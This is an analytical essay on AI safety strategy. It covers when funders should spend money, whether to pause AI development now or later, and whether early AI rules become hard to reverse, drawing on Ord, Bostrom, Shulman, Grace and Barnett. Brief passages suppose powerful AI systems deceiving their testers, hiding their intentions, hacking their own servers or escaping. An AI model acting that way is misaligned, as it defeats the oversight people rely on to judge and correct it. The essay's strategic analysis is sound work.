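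Campaigners and foundations cannot undo an acceleration in AI development once companies have hired the researchers and built the data centres. Other early mistakes are easier to repair, since a campaigner who offends a senator can apologise and a foundation that spends too much can look for new donors. The only remedy for an acceleration is to slow AI down later, which is difficult. Even the strict cap on computing power that Larsen and Dean considered would gain only about a year. If OpenAI's founding brought dangerous AI forward by a year, governments would need a policy that strict just to return to the original schedule.

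The evidence that early warnings sped up AI development is moderate for OpenAI, whose founders' emails show that they started the company partly out of fear of AI. It is weak for governments, which had other reasons to race. Warnings may also have slowed AI development, but this is just as hard to measure because there are few records of researchers who decided against joining an AI company or investors who turned one down.

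Some kinds of early action are much more likely to speed up AI development than others. Investing in a new AI company adds a competitor, even if its founders sincerely care about safety, and telling a government that whoever builds AGI first will gain permanent dominance could easily start a race. Training inspectors or working out how to verify a treaty gives nobody a reason to build AI faster.

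## Whether early spending leaves too little money for later

Even early work that does nothing to speed up AI costs money, and a funder who pays for it too soon may have little left when the danger comes. Suppose a funder has *M* at the start of a year. If the funder spends *x*, earns a return of *r* on the rest, and receives *g* in new gifts by the end of the year, it will then have (*M* − *x*)(1 + *r*) + *g*.

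Money spent on a false alarm is only wasted if returns and gifts replace it, so it counts toward *c* in the decision model. But if the later pivot needs that money and nothing has replaced it, the loss counts toward *b*, the damage to later action.

### A fund of 100

Suppose a fund starts at 100, earns 5% a year and receives no donations. At the start of each year the funder spends either 10% or 30% of the balance.

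| Spending rate and arrival of the danger | Spent by then | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year, danger after 3 years | 28 | 84 |
| 30% a year, danger after 3 years | 68 | 40 |
| 10% a year, danger after 12 years | 90 | 51 |
| 30% a year, danger after 12 years | 110 | 2.5 |

If the danger comes after three years, the slow funder has paid for less than half as much preparation as the fast one. The slow funder still has 84 in the bank, but that may be of little use because new organisations take time to hire people. If the danger comes after 12 years, the fast funder has almost run out of money, and its budget for the twelfth year is only 1, compared with 5.4 for the slow funder. Regular gifts can prevent this. If the fast funder received 10 at the end of every year, it would have 39 left after 12 years.

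The fast funder has also spent 20 more than the slow one by then, so the damage depends on how much of what it bought is still useful.

### Which work to pay for first

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some work is far more valuable when done early and some when done late. Someone who spends a decade on one way of making AI safe may find that it was the wrong one, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and it is a reason to delay research on specific dangers until they are close enough to understand well.

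Other work gains from an early start. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, skills are more valuable to people who have longer to use them, and an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He thought specific research done in 2014 might easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable in 2014 as later.

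When Ord wrote this, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. If the danger is only a few years away, new recruits have little time to recruit others, and research on specific systems is no longer premature. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that professionals in the field may already be betting on that. He still sees a strong case for slow work. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

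A funder who spends early on training people may have a larger field in year 12, perhaps with new donors in it, while one who spends early on research on current models may have little of lasting use by then. Saving money for later can also delay slow work too long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China, which is more valuable if timelines are long but takes so long that funders may need to start now.

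### How fast the models say to spend

Early advice was cautious about spending. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommended investing all funds while AGI was very unlikely within the decade, then spending about 3% a year once the median estimate for its arrival was a few decades away.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) recommended spending much more. In its model, a single funder starts with $4 billion and each year divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence both make the world better prepared. As preparation increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The user supplies about 40 inputs, including timelines, the difficulty of the problem, investment returns and how quickly research goes out of date.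 The model then searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success.

The table shows roughly what share of the fund it recommended spending each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5 to 6.5% |

They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. How much worse it was to spend too slowly also depended on timelines. With a median date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a steady 4% a year, but if safety was hard and the median date was 2050, it did less than 2% better.

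They assume diminishing returns, which makes both mistakes in the example smaller. They guess that doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research. If so, the fast funder has produced about 29% more research than the slow one by year three, and about 4% less by year twelve. Over the longer period, fast spending only slightly reduces the research done, and the main loss is the 48 missing from the bank.

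How much a shortage of money later would matter depends on what a funder can do at the last minute. In Cook and Corlouer's model, success was 56% more likely when a warning let the funder spend 20% of the remaining money during the final year than when there was no warning. The prospect of such a warning also raised the best rate of spending before it came, which they had not expected. They add that funders need a plan for that final year.

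These percentages are out of date, because funders have less time and more money than in 2022, and AI can do some of the research. Cook also spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of the inputs. Two papers from October 2026 are about when to use computing power rather than when to spend savings. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts Ord's tradeoff into equations: safety knowledge gained early protects more of AI's development, but more of it is obsolete by the time later models arrive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) covers who should pay for the computing power that safety research uses, and when.

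### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Cook and Corlouer's model does not include sudden losses of money. When they published it on 24 October 2022, they estimated the wealth behind effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, at $32.3 billion. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy eighteen days after publication. Halving the model's starting money reduces its measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22.

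Bankman-Fried had launched the FTX Future Fund that February. The fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022 and made grants of about $100 million, according to *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), its staff resigned and said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably break many of its promises. A Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute describes some recipients trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to.

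This loss shows how quickly the field could replace a large amount of money, although no pivot caused it. A year later, Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, estimated that the collapse had removed several hundred million dollars a year of expected funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants, was short by $450,000 a month. Two other grantmakers had relatively little money for the applications they received, about 500 and 600 respectively. But five new grantmakers had started that year, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $30 million to $42 million, up from about $18 million in 2022.

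Most of the recovery came from one older funder, Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2023 it had money but only one person working mainly on technical AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, puts the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and building the field at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026. It took until 2026, between three and four years after the collapse, for the increase since 2024 to exceed the loss that Skoglund and Jona described. If dangerous AI had arrived in 2024, the replacement money would have come too late.

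Some funders never recovered, including the Long-Term Future Fund. Its grants fell from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction. But people looking for small sums still have another source, because BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 small grants, most of them this year.

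The collapse is also a reason against saving. A funder who had kept most of the money in FTX for a later emergency would have lost that money, while researchers who had already spent their grants on training would still have had the training. Ordinary investments are much safer than a fraudulent exchange, but money saved in them might still not be there in ten years.

### Money in 2026

The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough, because the bulletin relies partly on guesses and counts some money twice. In September, Coefficient Giving said that its main limit was staff time. A funder in that position can't spend much faster, which reduces the danger of running out.

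Far more may be coming from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money:

- Anthropic has put shares worth about $74 billion into its own charitable fund, with no timetable for giving them away.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company would add roughly $53 billion (both valued at $95 a share).
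- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price, but can change their minds.

At the closing price on 23 November, the money from Anthropic and its employees was worth about $144 billion. If only 1% of it went to AI safety in a year, that would be about three quarters of what Manifund's listed funders expect to give in 2026. But most of it may go to other causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports hopes that it will fund global health and animal welfare. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

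*We need unhobbled donors*, a post written before the share sale, follows the asymmetry premise in arguing that existing donors should give quickly, because the new money may arrive too late and giving too early does little harm by comparison. Its author works in AI safety communications and policy, a field that would benefit, but the argument is sound if the new money comes. An older post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, made a similar case by predicting that new donors would fill the worst gaps within a couple of years. Total funding did grow, but the one new donor the post named, Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund, announced $20 million a year for AI safety and apparently never gave it, according to Manifund.

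### Depending on a few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and almost all its money comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Two smaller funds also draw on Moskovitz's money, so all three would shrink at once if he lost interest. In 2026 he joined Tallinn at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main round. He has also contributed to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

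Gifts from Anthropic's shareholders would make the field less dependent on him but more dependent on AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI shares would cut the money for checking AI companies just when that work might be most needed. The timing could be even worse for a funder who has spent too early. The funder would most likely discover the mistake because AI progress had leveled off, which would probably also lower AI share prices and reduce the gifts that were supposed to refill the fund.

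METR cannot take grants from the OpenAI Foundation without losing its independence, according to *We need unhobbled donors*. If independent donors have spent everything by 2030, a rich foundation tied to an AI company will not be able to replace them as a funder of organisations like METR.

Whether donors would return after a false alarm is harder to say. FTX is poor evidence, because its giving ended when it collapsed, not because of a false alarm. Tallinn's case is more encouraging, since he is giving $34 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round despite his disappointment with investing in AI companies. But he has worried about AI for well over a decade. Someone who started giving in 2026 because AGI seemed two years away might well switch to malaria nets in 2029, and the Anthropic founders' pledges would allow that switch.

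### When a funder can recover

Suppose the fast funder in the example realises after three years that the danger is further away and cuts spending from 30% to 10%. It will have 24 in year 12, about half as much as the funder who was slow all along. New gifts of 3.7 a year after the cut would close the gap. If it kept spending 30%, it would need nearly 14 a year to catch up. A funder can therefore recover from spending too early if it notices the mistake, can slow down, and still has some donors.

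The difficult part of spending early is slowing down later. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Grants like these let organisations hire good people, but a funder that stopped them early would destroy some of what it had paid for. A funder can spend quickly and still protect itself by keeping three or four years of basic support for its most important grantees in reserve, outside AI shares, which would have been enough to cover the gap that FTX left.

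## Whether to pause now or save the pause for later

Some people who take AI risk seriously think that pausing early would leave less willingness to pause later. If they are right, a pause that comes too early would delay progress by a few months and also prevent the later pause that would have mattered. This is the most direct challenge to the premise that acting too late is harder to recover from than acting too early.

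### Shulman's case for waiting

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose forecasts about superhuman AI have influenced the field, made this case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, though he agreed with the later statement about extinction.

Shulman expects AI progress to become much faster once AI can automate AI research. Systems built then would also be the first that could undermine nuclear deterrence or take over. Having six months instead of two to align them could make an enormous difference, while the same extra time would have achieved much less in 2023. He also expects far more political support for a pause once there is clear evidence of what AI can do.

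He adds that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, may use up the chance of a later one. If only the companies most worried about extinction pause, the least worried companies gain on them. A country that pauses alone also loses ground. The 2023 letter would have restricted the training of large models but left everyone free to build chip factories and data centres. The race could then be closer when the critical period arrived, and the leader would have less time to spare for safety.

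Shulman also thinks a pause is a poor use of political influence. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, argued that any given level of public concern will support only so many burdensome measures, so campaigners should choose ones that improve safety a lot without infuriating everyone else. He thought a six-month moratorium would infuriate people and improve safety little. Shulman agreed and preferred alignment research and giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies, but he said he might feel differently about a binding agreement backed by all the great powers.

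### What a pause uses up

A company with a three-month technical lead uses it up if it stops for three months while its rivals continue. This part of Shulman's argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only when some competitors keep going. If every major developer stops, the leader keeps its lead. A company can also protect its lead by promising to stop only if the others do. According to a protest organiser commenting on *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other laboratories verifiably did so too.

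Political willingness to pause is less like a fixed supply. It can fall after a disappointing pause, but it can also rise after a successful pause or a frightening event. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote in a forum discussion that he had usually thought of people as having "limited chips to spend on pausing". He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, because AI could by then help much more with the problems the pause was meant to solve. He thought this might make the later pause ten times as beneficial. But he granted that pausing today could make a later pause more likely, or less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it.

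If Davidson's figure is right, a later pause is worth ten times as much as an early one. Assuming the benefits add together, an early pause that reduces the chance of a later one by 10 percentage points loses as much as it gains. If it reduces the chance by 20 points, it does more harm than good. If it raises the chance by 10 points, its total value doubles. If it has no effect on the chance, both pauses are worth pursuing. People who agree that a later pause is ten times better can therefore still disagree about whether to pause now.

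### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom largely favours moving quickly, which surprised some readers because he had done much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal.

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that did not kill them might keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching increases their expected lifespan whenever

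(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%.

The next version allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of an immediate launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to wait is

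*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year would reduce the risk by more than roughly 2 percentage points, because about 2.5% of people would die during that year. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
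| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The reductions in risk are proportional, so a 10% reduction lowers a risk of 50% to 45%. The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate speed. If it is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

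So far the risk declines at a steady rate. Bostrom then supposes that progress depends on which systems researchers can study. Before AGI exists, they can work only with weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the research, which he calls a "safety windfall". He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. After that, he expects the pace to return to roughly what it was before AGI, then become very slow after several more years.

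In this version, the best policy is often to pause for months or a few years after the system exists but before using it widely. If the planner can also choose how fast to develop AGI, it is often best to speed up, so that the period of rapid safety progress comes sooner. Another version adds safety tests. If the system keeps passing them, the planner launches early, and if it keeps failing, the planner waits longer. This works better than setting a date in advance.

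### Why the model favours short delays

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves those of future generations for later work. This choice greatly affects the answer. Each year of delay means that about 2.5% of the people who count die, and no later generation can make up for the loss. If future people also count, those deaths are still terrible, but nearly all the value at stake remains after the delay.

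The best delay depends heavily on whether the model counts only people alive today. Suppose a planner instead cares only about whether humanity survives, and that other causes have a 0.1% chance of wiping it out each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is under 1% instead of 19%. This planner might still want to spend much of the delay studying a finished system, since counting only living people doesn't affect when research is most productive. But the planner would have far less reason to hurry to build one.

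In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing the analysis of living people first and leaving the rest of the analysis for a future that may never come. He also objects that the calculation is about people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about what happens after their deaths, and few would accept a 95% chance of extinction for a chance to live for a thousand years. Häggström thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, and Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent.

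Adding up years of life has a further problem. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. Under the first version, killing 96% of humanity so that the remaining 4% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average would be 56 years per person instead of 40. Most people would find this monstrous, including many who care only about people now alive.

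Bostrom has since said that he would not endorse this moral view all things considered, but thinks it deserves some weight. Giving it some weight is reasonable, since governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. But because his results assume this view, the short delays in them are not a recommendation for anyone who gives future generations much weight.

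The case for saving a pause relies more heavily on a separate assumption, the safety windfall. This assumption has some support, because early models may reveal little about later ones. Dario Amodei compares studying them to studying human psychology in bacteria. However, a system powerful enough to be worth studying may also be able to deceive its testers or escape. Shulman himself expects AI to be capable of hacking its own servers at this stage. Researchers would then find it hardest to trust what they learned from the most informative system.

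### How an early pause could prevent a later one

In the timing model, the planner can pause whenever that is best, and pausing early does not make it harder to pause again later. Bostrom separately lists ways that a pause could backfire. The first is that the pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they become less willing to pause when it would help. The list also includes compute overhang and pauses that never end.

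Another item on the list is that people who call for a pause may lose the public's trust if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. A pause that happened but disappointed people might at least leave inspectors or legal powers behind, which a failed campaign would not. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign could help by leading governments to fund more safety research as a milder alternative. He does not estimate how likely any of these effects are.

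### The case for pausing as soon as possible

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (June 2026), Katja Grace replies to people who want to pause AI "at some point, but not yet". Grace argues that nobody can stop AI at the exact moment when a pause becomes necessary, because stopping takes time and AI keeps improving meanwhile. She also argues that waiting until people are confident that the models are dangerous would mean starting much too late.

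Grace expects a first pause to make a second one much more likely. Governments would already have built the machinery for pausing, and would not be attempting something so important for the first time in an emergency. Grace also thinks that much of the public dislikes AI but believes nobody can stop it. A successful pause would show these people that institutions can control technology, and they might then demand more.

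The argument about speed is strongest for an international pause. Countries have to agree on terms and find ways to check that nobody is cheating, and negotiations often fail the first time. One country can act much faster. Several people commenting on Grace's post pointed to the recent case of Anthropic. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. One commenter thought the government could achieve most of a domestic pause by telling the big laboratories to stop, then working out the details later. But ordering companies to withdraw products is easier than making sure they have stopped developing new ones.

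The argument about machinery is sound, but governments can build much of the machinery without pausing. They can train inspectors, track chips and draft the legal orders in advance. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He wants people to have the option of slowing down if the evidence of danger becomes stronger. He expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, but he also worries that badly executed restrictions could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Building the brakes provides most of the practical benefit Grace describes and uses up little goodwill, but it would not show the public that a pause can work.

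### Whether a late pause would be harder

In July 2026 the writer Michael Dickens added another argument for pausing early. Shulman expects pausing to become easier as the danger becomes clearer, but Dickens expects it to become harder in several ways:

- Human-level AI would be extremely profitable, so companies would have more to lose from a pause and would lobby harder against it.
- AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the development of more powerful AI. It may do more for the latter, because improvements in ability are easier to measure than improvements in safety.
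- If one person with a good model can do work that once needed a team of experts, secret research becomes much harder to detect.
- A company that stops gives up profits for certain, while the catastrophe it hopes to avoid is uncertain. Dickens doubts that its leaders would weigh the two fairly.

He also thinks AI of this kind might disrupt society so much that plans made beforehand would no longer work. But he concedes that job losses could make the public hostile enough to AI to make a pause easier.

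Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. Willingness to slow down grew quickly once there was visible evidence of danger, as Shulman had predicted. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* said a pause or slowdown had become "pretty likely" after the Hugging Face hack. But the companies and the White House agreed only to audits and internal controls, which so far have not limited the pace of development. Commercial pressure had also grown, as AI was earning those companies far more money than in 2023.

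Money also affects whether people believe a company that asks for a pause. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. Rivals will be suspicious of a pause that protects a leading company's sales, and more so as those sales grow.

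### Does one pause make another less likely?

The disagreement therefore depends largely on the factual question of whether using one pause makes a second more or less likely. Nobody has paused AI development worldwide, so the evidence comes from other fields and from smaller interventions in AI.

In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger makes the best-known argument that influence grows with use. He objects to saving influence for the moment when it matters most, and cites research which found that when American presidents get laws through Congress, their later successes become more likely. People see that the president can get things done and become more willing to cooperate. However, some presidents may succeed repeatedly because they were popular or had large majorities to begin with. Hubinger also says that failure has the opposite effect,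 so his argument is only partly reassuring about an early pause. He recommends starting with small, clear successes.

A pause that looks like a failure might therefore make people less willing to pause again, even if one that looks like a success makes them more willing. Davidson thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. If he is right, a six-month pause in 2023 could have ended with no visible achievement and many complaints from companies.

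Nuclear testing is a closer comparison. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and President Kennedy said the following year that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. Yet in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, and they could largely enforce the ban by monitoring one another from a distance. The first pause made Americans less willing to rely on trust, but it didn't prevent a second agreement that was easier to check. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides in the meantime, so the first pause may have contributed little to the treaty.

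Carlsmith's account of the AI race helps explain why a broken pause does so much damage. In his example, the chance of extinction is 10% if two rival countries both go slowly and 50% if one rushes ahead and builds superintelligence first. Each may prefer to go slowly, but only if it expects the other to do the same. If both countries observe a pause, they have some reason to trust each other the next time, but if one cheats, the other will probably expect it to cheat again.

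Research on dangerous viruses has been paused several times. In January 2012, scientists who had made bird flu spread between ferrets agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and the halt lasted about a year. The American government stopped funding a wider group of experiments in 2014, lifted that pause in 2017 and ordered another in 2025. The earlier pauses did not use up the willingness to pause again. But the later pauses followed new alarms, including laboratory accidents in 2014 and the Covid-19 pandemic. The pauses also affected a small number of researchers rather than one of the world's largest industries.

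Covid-19 is the most discouraging example. One commenter on Grace's post doubted that countries were better prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, since many people resented the restrictions. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws weakening public health officials' powers, including some that had proved useful in the pandemic, even though scientists had learned to make vaccines much faster. Another commenter replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. That is a good reason to expect less public anger, but the companies and investors affected would certainly notice.

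AI has one early example of restraint that people later judged unnecessary. In February 2019 OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) cited those fears, about a model that now seems "quaint", as a reason to doubt Anthropic's new warning, though the blogger allowed that the company might be right this time. One blogger is weak evidence of a wider loss of trust, but this is the reaction that Bostrom predicts, and it has lasted for years.

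The American controls on AI models in 2026 suggest the opposite. The restrictions on Anthropic did not make officials unwilling to intervene again. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), which describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials do seem to have found the power easier to use after first using it. But restricting a release for a few weeks is much less disruptive than halting development, and it may even reduce safety if outsiders can no longer examine models that companies continue to improve in private.

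None of these cases supports the idea that willingness to pause is a fixed stock that every pause reduces. Willingness seems to depend more on whether people think the last pause worked, whether everyone kept to it, and whether something has frightened them since. One commenter on Grace's post put the odds at about 50-50 that an early pause would make a later one more likely. That is a fair estimate for pauses in general, but a collective pause with a clear purpose and a reliable way of checking compliance has better odds than a voluntary halt by one company that ends without results.

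### What would settle the question

A real pause that ended without any obvious danger would be a good test, because Grace and Shulman would expect different results. If Shulman is right that pausing uses up a limited willingness to stop, public support should fall, and legislators and companies should demand stronger evidence before pausing again. If Grace is right, the second pause should begin sooner and on weaker evidence, because the inspectors and legal orders would already exist. Researchers would have to compare periods when people were about equally worried about AI, since a new disaster could make a second pause likely whatever people thought of the first.

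Anyone judging the pause would also need to know its purpose. Organisers could announce beforehand what research they hoped to finish, how they would check compliance and what would count as failure. If people still called the pause pointless after it met those goals, that would be strong evidence for Shulman's side. If support fell after the pause missed its goals, that would show only that people dislike failed pauses.

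Anthropic's 14-day wait could be an early and much smaller test. It would support Grace's view if the company kept the wait after the first few models, made it longer or persuaded a competitor to adopt it. It would support Shulman's if the staff found nothing useful to do in the two weeks and the company quietly dropped the practice. But a company that waits alone gives up part of its lead, so even a failure would be weak evidence about a pause that every company had to observe.

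## Early rules that become permanent, and rules built to be reversed

A pause may be hard to repeat, but a pause or a law may also be hard to end. If legislators pass a bad rule in 2027 and nobody can repeal it before dangerous AI arrives, it takes the place of a better one. This harm counts toward *b*, the damage that early action does to later action.

### Why laws outlast their reasons

Suppose a country requires a licence to train any AI model above a certain size, and an agency hires inspectors to issue the licences. Large companies set up compliance departments, then notice that the licence keeps smaller rivals out. A few years later, researchers find that small models can be just as dangerous, so the size limit no longer makes sense. The inspectors and the large companies still have reasons to keep it, while many of the companies that would gain from repeal don't exist yet. Repeal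 also needs a new majority, and legislatures pass few laws. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

In *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff examined more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote has about as much support as one that gets 49.5%, so any later difference between them probably comes from one having passed. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Acts of Congress were similarly persistent.

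Policies that affected more people or had more news coverage were less likely to last, so a law on AI might be easier to change than most. The finding that a narrow win can keep a policy in place for decades should also worry people who want to wait, because a narrow defeat could block one for as long.

### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks early regulation could bring about the future it is meant to prevent. In Wiblin's *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025), he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%. But he thinks nobody yet understands AI or its economics well enough to govern it, and that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices limit later ones.

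One of Ball's examples is open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. If a government worried about terrorists made such models illegal, everyone would have to rent AI from a few companies. If the greater danger then turned out to be a company worth $50 trillion that no government could control, the law would have removed one of the best defences against it. Ball admits that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible, but he argues that a large, early decision either way could be a mistake that is hard to correct.

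The technology could also change in ways that make a rule useless. Ball notes that future models might keep learning after release, either by holding far more text in working memory or by changing their own internal settings. Those two designs would need different rules. A law that requires testing before release would work badly for models that change their own settings, because the model in use would soon differ from the one inspectors tested.

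Anton Leicht makes a similar argument in *A Moving Target*, using the fall of Singapore. The British had built heavy artillery to stop an attack from the sea to the south, but the Japanese came overland from the north.

Ball makes exceptions for measures that would help in almost any future, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, partly because new "reasoning" models had impressed him. He also thinks democratic governments should mostly react to problems. Reacting works for harms that a country can survive and learn from, but not for a danger whose first clear sign comes after it can no longer be stopped.

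Waiting also closes off options. Ball himself predicts that screenwriters, therapists and teachers' unions will use regulation to protect their jobs from AI, so other people will write rules even if safety advocates hold back. And a company growing toward a value of $50 trillion will be harder to regulate each year. Ball makes a strong case against detailed rules about how to build AI, but a weaker one against acting early at all.

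### A pause with no end date

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that a pause meant to be short could last indefinitely. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years. He thought governments could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning, keep extending a temporary pause, or allow AI in principle but regulate it so heavily that hardly anyone builds it. He thinks the last of these is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990.

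Barnett expects a temporary pause to continue by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe. The main worry is that a model could hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. If companies had to rule that out before resuming, they might need decades. Governments might also hesitate to end a long pause because of the compute overhang.

Barnett also thinks a very long pause would need frightening methods of enforcement. By one estimate he uses, training a human-level AI could eventually take as little computing as $1 million bought in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years. Even if a worldwide ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, prices would return to their old level within about a decade, and better algorithms would reduce the cost further. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers and the researchers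 who publish new methods. Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he is unsure. He fears the resulting distrust could outlast the ban, much as East Germans still vote differently from West Germans.

One critic replied that people would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, Barnett's argument about enforcement is a reason to expect the pause to end. The ban he describes is most believable for the first ten or twenty years, when dangerous AI still needs large data centres and inspectors can leave people without them alone.

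### What became of earlier moratoria

Barnett divides past moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The table includes most of his examples, brought up to date.

| Halt | Began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958 | Broke down in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests |
| Some experiments combining DNA from different organisms | 1974 | Scientists agreed in 1975 to resume most of them under safety rules |
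| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | 2011 | A three-month halt became part of a full phase-out, completed in 2023 |
| Some genetic health tests sold to American consumers | 2013 | The regulator allowed them again in stages from 2015 |
| American funding for "gain-of-function" virus research | 2014 | Restored in 2017, paused again in 2025, banned for dangerous work in 2026 |

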